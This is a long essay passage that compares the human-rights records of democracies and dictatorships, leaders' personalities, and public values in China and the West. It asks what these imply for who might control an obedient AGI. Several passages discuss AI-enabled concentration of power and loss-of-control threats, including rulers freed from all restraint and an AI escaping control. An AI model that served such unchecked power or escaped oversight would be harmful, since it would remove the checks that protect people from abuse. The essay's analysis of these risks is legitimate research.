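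These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Rummel usually picked a figure near the middle of the published estimates, and many of those were guesses by people with a political interest in the answer. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figure of about a million deaths for communist Yugoslavia and found it badly inflated. Most historians now put the Soviet total at well under half of Rummel's 62 million. In 2005 Rummel added 50 million deaths under colonial rule, where he had earlier counted fewer than one million. Several of the colonial powers had elected parliaments, so the change weakens his comparison between types of government.

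The gap is still too large for bad sources to explain all of it. Even if the true totalitarian figure were only a quarter of Rummel's, it would be about 17 times his figure for democracies. Three regimes (the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany) account for about 70 percent of his total, so most dictatorships did not kill on that scale.

Dictatorships are also more often poor and at war, which could explain some of the killing. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff addressed this by comparing only countries already in crisis. She studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit mass murder in these crises. The risk was about two and a half times as high where the ruling group held an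 ideology that excluded part of the population, so rulers' beliefs seem to matter as well as the type of government.

For less extreme abuses, a little democracy doesn't seem to help. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) compared 147 countries from 1976 to 1996 in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*. Among the less democratic countries, the level of democracy made no clear difference to how much governments killed, tortured and imprisoned their opponents. Above a certain threshold, more democracy went with less abuse. Davenport's later book, *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), found that competitive elections with wide participation did more to reduce violence than formal checks on the executive, and that armed conflict weakened the effect.

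Part of this relationship may be true by definition. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones pointed out in 2014 that some standard measures of democracy take political violence into account, so a violent government automatically scores as less democratic. In their tests, independent courts were among the better predictors of restraint.

More recent figures look similar. Amnesty International recorded at least 1,518 executions in 2024, including at least 972 in Iran and 25 in the United States. The total leaves out China, where Amnesty believes the state secretly executes thousands of people a year. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 361 journalists in prison on 1 December 2024. China held the most, with 50, but Israel, which V-Dem classes as an electoral democracy, came second with 43, almost all of them Palestinians.

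### Famine

A government can also let people starve without ordering anyone's death. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no working democracy has ever had a famine. Famines rarely threaten more than a tenth of a country's population, so a government can usually prevent one by distributing food or hiring people for public works. An elected government with a free press has strong reasons to do so, because voters will punish it if it fails. The press also tells the government where people are going hungry.

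China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people, fits this account well. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. India has had no famine on anything like that scale since independence in 1947.

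Critics have found possible exceptions to Sen's claim. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin examines food crises in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Whether these count as famines in working democracies depends on how strictly one defines "famine" and "working democracy". These crises were far smaller than China's famine, so they are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that democracy makes enormous famines very unlikely.

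Democracy has been much less successful at preventing ordinary hunger than famine. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India would have had 3.9 million fewer deaths a year if its death rate had been as low as China's. At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years or so as China had in its famine. A famine makes news and can bring down a government, whereas chronic malnutrition seldom does either.

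In Sen's account, elected leaders prevent famines because they would otherwise lose office, so the explanation does not require Indian prime ministers to have been kinder than Mao.

### Why the totals can't separate character from constraint

The same is true of the figures on killing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of dictators and 5 percent of elected leaders want to commit mass murder, and that other people stop one in five of those dictators but nine in ten of those elected leaders. Then 4 percent of dictators and 0.5 percent of elected leaders would commit mass murder, even though the two groups were equally ruthless.

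But a difference in character could produce the same result. Suppose 8 percent of dictators and 1 percent of elected leaders wanted to commit mass murder, and other people stopped half of them under each system. The rates would again be 4 percent and 0.5 percent.

The two cases look the same until AI removes the restraints on leaders. The share of elected leaders who commit mass murder then rises tenfold in the first case, from 0.5 to 5 percent, but only doubles in the second, to 1 percent. Telling which case is correct requires evidence about the leaders themselves.

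### Rating leaders' personalities

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) offers the most direct comparison. It uses ratings of 157 candidates in 81 national elections between June 2016 and July 2019, taken from a survey of more than 1,800 scholars. On average, about six experts rated each candidate. The paper classifies 14 of the candidates, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump, as autocrats because observers often describe them that way.

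The experts rated both the standard "Big Five" personality traits and the "Dark Triad". The latter consists of narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, lack of remorse and impulsiveness) and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). Psychologists use these terms for traits that everyone has to some degree, so a high score is not a diagnosis. These were the averages on a scale from 0 to 4:

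| Trait | 14 autocrats | 143 other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 |
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 |

Nai and Toros give the gap in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. With the actual groups of 14 and 143, the gap is nearly 1.2 standard deviations, which is large. The gap falls from 0.90 points on the scale to 0.50 when the comparison is only with other right-wing candidates.

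This is limited evidence about dictators. All 14 autocrats stood in competitive elections, so the study leaves out the leaders of China and North Korea. They had also all reached high office, while the comparison group included candidates who lost. If callous people are better at winning, some of the gap may reflect electoral success rather than autocracy. The highest scorers for narcissism also included a democratic leader, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, who scored above 3.5.

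A bigger problem is that hardly any of the experts can have known the leaders personally, so they were judging public behaviour. An expert who knows that a leader jails opponents will naturally rate that leader as callous. The rating then can't explain the jailing, because it was partly based on the jailing.

Experts also disagree with each other. Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, asked seven Belgian specialists in American politics to rate Trump on a 60-item personality questionnaire. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, anything under about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Agreement was 0.71 for agreeableness, but 0.53 for extraversion, 0.47 for both openness and neuroticism, and 0.31 for conscientiousness. Few politicians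 have spent more time on television than Trump, so agreement about a secretive dictator might well be lower.

Averaging several ratings cancels out some of this disagreement but doesn't remove a bias that most raters share. The experts in Nai and Toros's survey leaned somewhat to the left. Wright and Tomlinson (2018), in *Personality Profiles of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump*, found that people's ratings of Trump depended on their politics, and that experts' ratings resembled those of Clinton voters. That might mean the experts were biased, or that Clinton voters judged him accurately. Other studies have found experts less partisan than the public.

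Better evidence about dictators is unlikely to arrive soon, partly because scholars in a dictatorship can seldom publish assessments of the dictator's psychopathy. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found 40 studies of dark traits in politicians. Four in five relied on third-party ratings, half were about American politicians, and most concerned Western democracies.

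### Malevolent leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) makes the fullest argument that leaders' character matters. It adds sadism to the three dark traits and argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao scored very high on all of them. For example, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people, and according to Albert Speer, one of Hitler's ministers, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted against him.

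They expect such people to reach the top of violent and lawless political systems more often than chance would predict, because anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage there. If that is right, dictatorships select worse leaders as well as restraining them less. The essay was one of the first to describe what this could mean for AI. A dictator of this kind with an obedient AGI, and perhaps technology that kept him from dying of old age, would have nobody left to restrain him.

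Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the link between character and atrocity could partly be hindsight, because historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook them in leaders who did good. They also think it plausible that fanatical ideologies have done more damage than leaders' personalities. Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia suggests that a sincere ideologue can be dangerous without being greedy or sadistic.

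Leaders who share an ideology can behave very differently. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev were communists like Stalin but did far less harm. Stalin's secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. The Soviet system had changed little when he died in March 1953, yet within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

Khrushchev's own career complicates the point. As a party boss in Moscow and then Ukraine, he helped carry out Stalin's purges. He denounced them later, when he was in charge and no longer had to fear Stalin. Whatever his private standards were, he took part in mass murder when he might have been killed for refusing.

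Screening out malevolent people, which Althaus and Baumann want to make possible, would therefore help only partly, and it would be hard to do. Present tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever candidate can cheat. People who have met dictators have also often misjudged them. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and President Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

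Another study supports the idea that a leader's character matters most where little restrains it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths come at roughly random times, so a change in the economy afterwards probably results from the change of leader. Growth did change after these deaths, most strongly in autocracies, and especially in those with few limits on the leader's power. In democracies, the change of leader made little difference. The study covers only economic growth, and skill at managing an economy is different from decency, but the same reasoning ought to apply to cruelty.

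### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

King Leopold II comes close to a natural experiment because he ruled two countries at once under different constraints. In Belgium, where he reigned from 1865 to 1909, he was a constitutional monarch. His acts needed a minister's signature, and the ministers answered to an elected parliament. During his reign, Belgium banned factory work by children under 12 and, in 1893, gave all adult men the vote. He was forceful and often got his way, but Belgians did not have to fear that he would have them killed.

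From 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium was also the sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium. It belonged to him rather than to Belgium, and it had no parliament. He claimed the land that villagers were not farming, along with the rubber and ivory on it, and paid his agents according to how much they collected. Soldiers took women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber. They burned villages that resisted, and sometimes cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted bullets. No reliable census exists, and estimates of the population decline range from about one million to more than ten million. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths.

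King Leopold II treated his subjects in Belgium differently from those in the Congo. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, one of the originators of selectorate theory, argued in 2007 that the two political systems explain the difference, since Leopold depended on the support of many people in Belgium and very few in the Congo. His character was presumably the same in both places, so it cannot alone explain the difference.

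However, the two places differed in more than their constitutions. The Congolese were Africans, whom most Europeans of the time regarded as inferior, and Leopold never visited them. The French Congo, across the river, is one test of how much this mattered, because it belonged to a democratic republic. France handed much of it to private companies in 1899, and they also used hostages and forced labour to get rubber. After an official inquiry documented the abuses in 1905, the French government kept the report secret. So Africans under an elected government could suffer much as they did under an absolute king.

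Pressure from people who could speak and vote freely ended Leopold's rule. A British consul, Roger Casement, published an account of the atrocities in 1904, the journalist E. D. Morel led an international campaign, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took over the territory. The worst abuses then declined, although forced labour continued. The Congolese had no vote, so their protection depended on foreigners hearing about the abuses and caring enough to act. A ruler who controlled both the information and the means of force might never face that kind of pressure.

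### What democracies have done to foreigners

The French Congo was one of several colonies where people suffered badly under a democracy's rule. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when Britain's parliament was ultimately responsible for India. Sen, who lived through the famine as a child, counts it as evidence for his theory, because the people who starved could not vote out the government in London. In the 1950s, British authorities in Kenya held tens of thousands of people in camps, where guards tortured many of them. In 2013, Britain expressed regret and agreed to compensate more than 5,000 survivors.

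Elections can even make things worse for people who have no vote. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that European settlers were more murderous toward native peoples where they governed themselves than where a distant king or official restrained them. The settlers wanted the land, and their representatives gave it to them.

Alexander Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that democracies were somewhat more likely than other governments to attack enemy civilians when a war dragged on and casualties mounted. For example, the American firebombing of Tokyo on one night in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people. Downes argues that elected leaders are under pressure to win and to save their own soldiers' lives.

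Secret operations keep even voters from knowing what their government does. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. One of them, in 1954, helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz. A civil war began six years later. A UN-backed truth commission estimated that about 200,000 people died or disappeared in it, and that the state was responsible for most of these cases. The United States supported several of the governments that carried out these killings, though it did not order most of the killings itself.

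This record is strong evidence that constraints on leaders are important. Elected leaders, and often their voters, have accepted things abroad that they would not have tolerated at home. This double standard matters a great deal for AGI because most of humanity will be foreign to whichever government controls it. About 96 percent of the world's people live outside the United States, and about 83 percent live outside China.

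Democracies correct their own abuses more often than authoritarian governments do, even when the victims are foreigners. Newspapers exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, and in 1975 Congress investigated the CIA's assassination plots. But these corrections came after the harm, and they relied on soldiers, officials and journalists who knew what had happened and were free to talk about it. If an AI did the soldiers' and officials' work, there would be fewer witnesses to report abuses.

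### Whether absolute power would corrupt or improve its holder

No ruler in history has had complete security, unlimited wealth and an adviser that knew everything, so the historical record may be a poor guide to someone who had all three. Seth Herd makes this argument in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a 2026 debate on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. Past rulers did much of their harm because they feared being overthrown or wanted other people's labour and land. A ruler whose AI provided safety and abundance would have neither motive. If he cared about others even slightly more than he wished them ill, he could tell the AI to make everyone's life better and would give up almost nothing by doing so.

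Herd argues that one person in charge of an obedient superintelligence might be less dangerous than millions of people who each had an AI capable of taking over the world. Herd thinks well under 1 percent of people may be sadistic towards most others, but admits that such people are more common among the powerful. Herd doesn't call this arrangement safe and would rather nobody built an obedient superintelligence. Herd's opponent, who writes as cousin_it, is more worried about what an elite in control of such AI would do to everyone else.

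Experiments give some support to both sides. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had participants divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose more often took a larger share for themselves at the group's expense. Participants who scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too. Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues (2018) found that power over other people went with aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life, which a ruler with AGI would also have in abundance, went with less of both.

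Herd could reply that leaders in the money game gained by taking from others, which a ruler with unlimited wealth would have no need to do. Leopold's case suggests that greed is harder to satisfy than that. He was already one of the richest men in Europe and had nothing to fear from the Congolese, yet he exploited them and spent much of the profit on palaces and monuments. Some things rulers want will also stay scarce however productive AI becomes, such as admiration, revenge, or having other people live by the ruler's religion.

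Commenters in the LessWrong debate raise further doubts. One argues that people often improve morally because something unpleasant forces them to, and that comfort makes them complacent. A three-year-old who got everything he asked an AI for, for example, would probably not grow into the best version of himself. Another points out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might want to control what people say and believe. Herd answers that the easiest way to win approval would be to give people good lives, but concedes that the ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him. Herd suggests that this need not be very harmful in itself, but most people would consider losing the ability to think badly of their ruler a very serious harm.

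Even on Herd's optimistic view, the outcome would depend on one person, whom nobody could replace if that view turned out to be wrong. An elected leader with bad values can do damage for four or five years, but a ruler made secure by AI could do it for the rest of his life or longer.

### Chinese or American control

The same disagreement appears in arguments about whether the world should prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, another LessWrong discussion, begins with a question from a citizen of neither country. The questioner assumes for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the interests of the state that controlled it, and asks why a foreigner should expect the American one to be better.

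The most persuasive reply is that the United States is better able to correct mistakes. Its courts, free press, independent organisations and regular elections would give it several chances to change direction while AGI was developing. An American engineer who discovered something alarming could tell a journalist. In China, one party controls the courts and the media, and the same leader could remain in charge throughout. This argument doesn't depend on American leaders being good people. One commenter has a low opinion of President Trump's character but still prefers American control, because he would face more constraints than China's leader. Several commenters also cite Xinjiang and the suppression of protest in Hong Kong as evidence of what the party will do to people who resist it.

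Xi Jinping has spoken against what he calls "welfarism", and his government has preferred investing in industry to giving households money. Some commenters think China would share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States because the United States is so unequal, but this record gives reason to doubt that. Americans could also vote for a very different economic policy if AGI took their jobs, an option Chinese citizens would not have.

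The best counterargument is that the American safeguards may not survive advanced AI. A reply to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (June 2026) observes that people talk as if "democracy" would control an American AGI, when in practice whoever held office at the time would control it. That person would have sought power all their life and might use the AGI to keep it. Foreigners would have even less reason to feel safe, since American elections were never meant to protect them. The essay itself raises the possibility that the United States would automate its sanctions, so that people anywhere could lose access to banking for opposing its policies.

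The essay also argues that the Communist Party's fear of rivals could make it quicker to stop an AI that was escaping control. This might reduce accidents, but it doesn't make the party a safer owner of an AI that obeys. One reader objects that the essay underrates how well the party could use AI to enforce loyalty, and the author agrees that this part is vague. The author is ambivalent overall but, as a citizen of an American ally, would probably be happier if the United States won.

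China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. But for most of those years China was too weak to fight far from home, so its record abroad, like an elected leader's record at home, may reflect what it was able to do rather than what it was willing to do. China's treatment of its own citizens is a better guide because it has had the most power over them, and that treatment is worse than America's treatment of Americans.

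The American advantage is therefore largest for American citizens and smaller for foreigners, and it would mostly disappear if a president used AGI to escape control by the courts and voters. As one commenter in the earlier discussion points out, people rarely get to choose between the two countries. The more realistic choice is between AGI in the United States alone and AGI in both countries, a few months apart.

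## Whether values differ between countries, and whether leaders share them

Governments might also differ because their citizens want different things. If most Chinese people preferred a powerful leader and cared little about individual freedom, their government might be giving them what they wanted. Surveys of public values would then be a rough guide to how the government would use AGI.

### What people want from their governments

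The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, asks people in dozens of countries similar questions. Its researchers interviewed 3,036 people in China in 2018. *Importance of democracy (Q250)* (2023) reports that 48.5 percent of them rated the importance of living in a democracy at 10 out of 10, and about 83 percent rated it at 8 or more.

Zhong and Inglehart (2024), in *China as Number One?*, compared the Chinese answers with those from other countries. These are some of the results, in percent:

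| View | China | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic rule is good | 90 | 91 | 70 | 84 |
| A leader who can ignore parliament and elections is bad | 57 | 32 | 34 | 66 |
| Army rule is bad | 57 | 85 | 83 | 81 |
| Choosing leaders in free elections is part of democracy | 78 | 92 | 90 | 82 |
| Civil rights that protect people from oppression are part of democracy | 88 | 84 | 86 | 76 |

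Taiwan and South Korea are democracies, yet people there were less likely than people in China to object to a leader who could ignore parliament. South Koreans still defended their parliament when their president declared martial law in December 2024. Crowds gathered outside the building, and legislators voted the order down within hours. Across the countries surveyed, more than two-fifths of people favoured a leader who could ignore parliament, according to Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world*.

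In another chapter of the same book, the political scientist Wenfang Tang reads the Chinese answers differently, arguing that the public supports "democratic authoritarianism", in which a strong leader looks after people's welfare in return for their support. Tang reports that 54 percent of Chinese respondents favour a strong leader, which can't be right if 57 percent called such a leader a bad thing. Several of Tang's charts show average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 54 percent may be an average that Tang mistook for a percentage. Zhong and Inglehart, who edited the book, reject Tang's conclusion and think Chinese political values are fairly ordinary for a country at China's level of development.

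A harder problem is that people may mean different things by "democracy". The survey's questions don't define the word, as Voter Study Group's *Follow the Leader*, an American study that borrowed them, points out. Most Chinese respondents included free elections in their idea of democracy, but some may believe China already has them. Local legislators there elect the members of the legislature above them, and Tang describes these contests as quite competitive within the party.

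Questions about freedom have the same weakness. In an earlier wave of the survey, respondents rated how much choice and control they had over their lives. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.68 in China, 0.66 in Germany and 0.53 in Japan, the lowest of all. Few people would conclude that Japan is less free than China. The answers probably reflect how people feel about their jobs, families and prospects as well as what their government allows.

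The biggest gap concerns authority. In 2018, 61 percent of Chinese respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing, compared with 23 percent in Hong Kong, 19 percent in Taiwan, 18 percent in South Korea and 2 percent in Japan. The other four places share much of China's Confucian heritage, so culture alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The Chinese figure was 24 percent in 1990, the year after the army killed protesters in Beijing, and it rose from 41 to 61 percent between 2013 and 2018. John James Kennedy, who wrote the chapter on these results, thinks the later rise reflects Xi Jinping's nationalist messaging. If so, the government shaped public values as well as responding to them.

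Living in a democracy may teach people to value the personal choice and equality it offers. *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy* found that support for these, which researchers call "emancipative values", had risen around the world since the early 1990s, but considerably more in established democracies.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known international study of moral preferences about AI is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose who should die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

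The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing an old one. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers, three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with many East Asian and Muslim countries
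- a Southern cluster, with Latin America and some countries with French influence

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People from countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Countries tended to agree about which choice was better and differed mostly in how strongly they preferred it. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020, when they asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three versions of a dilemma over whether to kill one person to save five. Participants everywhere ranked the versions in the same order of acceptability, but those in some countries were much more willing to sacrifice the one person.

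The website's visitors chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated. They also had to choose whom the car would kill, with no option to treat everyone equally. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that most people took that option when they had it. The preferences for saving women or people of high status may therefore come partly from the design of the game.

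Even a perfect version of the experiment would reveal little about how a government will behave. German players, like most others, tended to spare the young, but Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving decided in 2017 that a car must not distinguish between people by age. The commission may well have been right, but if an elected government's advisers can set aside a majority's moral preference, a dictator can too. The experiment also didn't cover the choices that matter most here, such as whether to imprison critics.

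### Trust in AI and surveillance

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. In late 2025 the communications firm Edelman found that 87 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Online panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, which probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it. People's experience of technology could explain some of the rest. Bequelin notes that for most Chinese citizens, technical progress since the 1970s has meant visibly better housing, transport and health care.

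People in other countries don't share this trust in the Chinese government. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted the European Union was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

Attitudes to surveillance do not differ consistently between democracies and autocracies either. Tang puts Chinese support at 73 percent for video surveillance in public places, 57 percent for monitoring emails and other online communication, and 51 percent for secretly collecting information about people, though these figures too may be averages. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Attitudes toward government surveillance* reports that in a different survey in 2016, 91 percent of people in democratic Taiwan and 64 percent of Americans accepted public cameras. Support for monitoring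 emails and internet use was 42 percent in Taiwan and 23 percent in the United States.

Approval also depends on what people know. In an experiment, Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao told some Chinese students that social credit systems, which reward and punish people for their conduct, could be used for political repression. Those students' support for the systems fell significantly. Telling others that the systems helped to keep order did not raise support, probably because state media had already made that argument familiar. A government that controls the news can therefore gain approval for surveillance partly by not mentioning that it can also be used for repression.

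### Asking questions when an answer could be punished

People who hide their opinions from the government also hide them from pollsters, because praising the party is the safe answer to a stranger. Some people refuse to take part or choose "don't know", so the remaining answers come from people who are more contented or more cautious.

Researchers try to get around this with list experiments. Suppose 1,000 people see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, and the average is 2.1. Another 1,000 people, chosen at random, see the same four statements plus "I support the Communist Party", and their average is 2.7. The difference of 0.6 suggests that about 60 percent of people support the party. A person's answer reveals their own view of the party only if they agree with all five statements or none, so researchers choose harmless statements that make those answers rare.

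Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China and published the results in 2024. More than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 percent. The researchers regard this as an upper limit, because some people may have been afraid to answer honestly even in a list experiment. Their results also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

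List experiments need large samples, and people who find the task confusing or boring give unreliable counts. In 2015 Timothy Frye and colleagues found that Vladimir Putin's approval rating of over 80 percent was mostly real, since list experiments lowered it by less than ten points. When they repeated the work in 2020 and 2021, the experiments lowered his rating by more, but they also found signs that the method was underestimating support. So the true figure for China could be higher than 70 percent.

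Even so, the party would probably have majority support by most of these estimates, and that counts in its favour. Hundreds of millions of adults could still oppose the party and be afraid to admit it.

### From citizens to their leaders

Nobody has put these questions to the Politburo, the small group that runs the Chinese Communist Party. The best evidence that leaders resemble their citizens comes from other political systems. In a 2022 review of experiments on both political elites and the public, Joshua Kertzer found that the two groups usually responded similarly. But most of the studies took place in democracies, and few of the participants were heads of government.

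There are two reasons to expect a larger gap between leaders' values and the public's in an autocracy. The public doesn't choose its leader for sharing its values, and it can't vote out a leader who departs from them. The Chinese public that valued democracy so highly in 2018 had no say that March when the legislature voted 2,958 to two, with three abstentions, to remove the limit on Xi's time as president.

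Official doctrine is no more reliable. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and Stalin's secret police began their worst period of mass executions the following year. China's constitution contains similar guarantees. In 2018 Marxist students from Peking University and elsewhere went to Shenzhen to support workers trying to form a union at the company Jasic. The police detained dozens of the students, though they were acting on the party's own teaching about workers.

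### What governments promise about AI

Democratic and authoritarian governments have endorsed similar principles for AI. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles in 2019 that call for developers to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's that contain the same phrase.

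Xi launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI that puts people first, protects privacy and always remains under human control. It also stresses national sovereignty and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Two months earlier, Meta had removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a covert propaganda campaign that the company linked to Chinese law enforcement.

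China followed this with an action plan in 2025 and an intergovernmental body for AI cooperation in July 2026. The countries that joined included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, according to the German broadcaster DW. Xi warned in a speech at the time that countries must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, takes such statements as evidence that China would cooperate.

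Xi repeated the point to President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. He said the two countries should "maintain human control over AI technologies", according to *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. According to China's official account of the meeting, Trump supported dialogue and cooperation. But *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump had posted a few hours earlier that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and had told the United Nations that week that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control it. Judged by their public statements alone, Xi was more cautious about AI than Trump.

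But an AI that obeyed a dictator's every order would also be under "human control", since the term does not specify which humans. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion by China specialists at a Stanford University project, notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, among other things. Gardels goes further, equating AI alignment in China with ideological alignment with the party. That is probably an overstatement, since Chinese researchers also work on the technical problem of AI that disobeys its operators. But in September the minister of state security put threats to the political system first in a list of AI's dangers.

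The European Union's AI Act is much more specific than China's 2023 initiative, which contains no comparable bans. Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI, including social scoring and software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based only on their personality. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person. Yet the Act exempts military and national security uses, which are the ones a ruler would want most. Member states can also test its limits, as Hungary did in March 2025 when its parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. Campaigners argued that this broke the Act, and they could take their complaint to the courts and EU institutions, whereas Chinese citizens have nowhere to take a complaint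 about the party's surveillance.

Governments have been least willing to bind themselves on weapons. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves commanders to work out what is appropriate. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up any way to verify compliance.

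### When a standard is worse and not merely different

Someone could grant that these differences in law and practice are real but deny that they make one government worse than another. Moral relativists hold that standards are right or wrong only relative to a culture or way of life. The American Anthropological Association took roughly this view in 1947, when it warned the United Nations against a declaration of human rights based only on Western values. Its members knew that colonial powers had often justified conquest by claiming a superior morality.

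Relativists have trouble explaining how someone can be right to disagree with their own society. If a culture's standards are whatever most of its members accept, a reformer is wrong until most people agree, and if they are whatever its rulers declare, a dictator can't be wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams also pointed out that relativism can't support a universal duty of tolerance, because that duty would itself apply to every culture. For example, a relativist who thinks it wrong for Americans to impose their standards on China has accepted at least one standard that isn't relative.

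Pluralists claim more modestly that several forms of government, but not all, can be legitimate. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls described an imaginary country, Kazanistan, which does not treat its citizens as political equals. Rawls thought liberal societies should still respect it, because it is peaceful, protects basic human rights and consults every group. Its citizens may dissent, and its officials must answer them seriously. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel Bell defends something closer to the Chinese system, in which villages hold elections and top leaders are promoted on merit. Bell accepts that China falls well short of this ideal.

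Rawls's test is less demanding than democracy, but the Chinese government would struggle to pass it. Kazanistan would not jail a citizen for a petition. So a person can reject the idea that every country should copy the West and still think that some of the Chinese government's actions are wrong by any reasonable standard.

Another argument is that subjects' apparent agreement is weak evidence if they can't object to a ruler's mistakes or replace the ruler. Williams argued that people's acceptance of a government doesn't justify its power if that power produced their acceptance. On this view, a system is wrong when its subjects can't refuse or revise it, even if they seem content and the ruler is kind.

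This argument has the advantage of not requiring outsiders to know how Chinese people ought to live. Those who like the present system could keep it. The argument also covers the case Seth Herd raised, of a ruler whose AI makes everyone think highly of him. Approval might then reach 100 percent without justifying his rule.

The power to revise a system is a matter of degree. Critics can reply that nobody fully consents to any government, since even Americans can't opt out of taxes, and amending the US constitution takes the agreement of three-quarters of the states. But Americans can campaign against both without going to prison. More troublingly, an American AGI would also fail this test for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections.

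### The party's case and its critics

The Chinese government says it rules with the people's consent. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, it argues that Western voters matter only on election day, whereas China's "whole-process people's democracy" consults people continuously and delivers results. It also argues that a country's own people should judge whether it is democratic. Since 1991 the government has ranked the right to subsistence first among human rights, reasoning that other rights mean little to someone who is starving.

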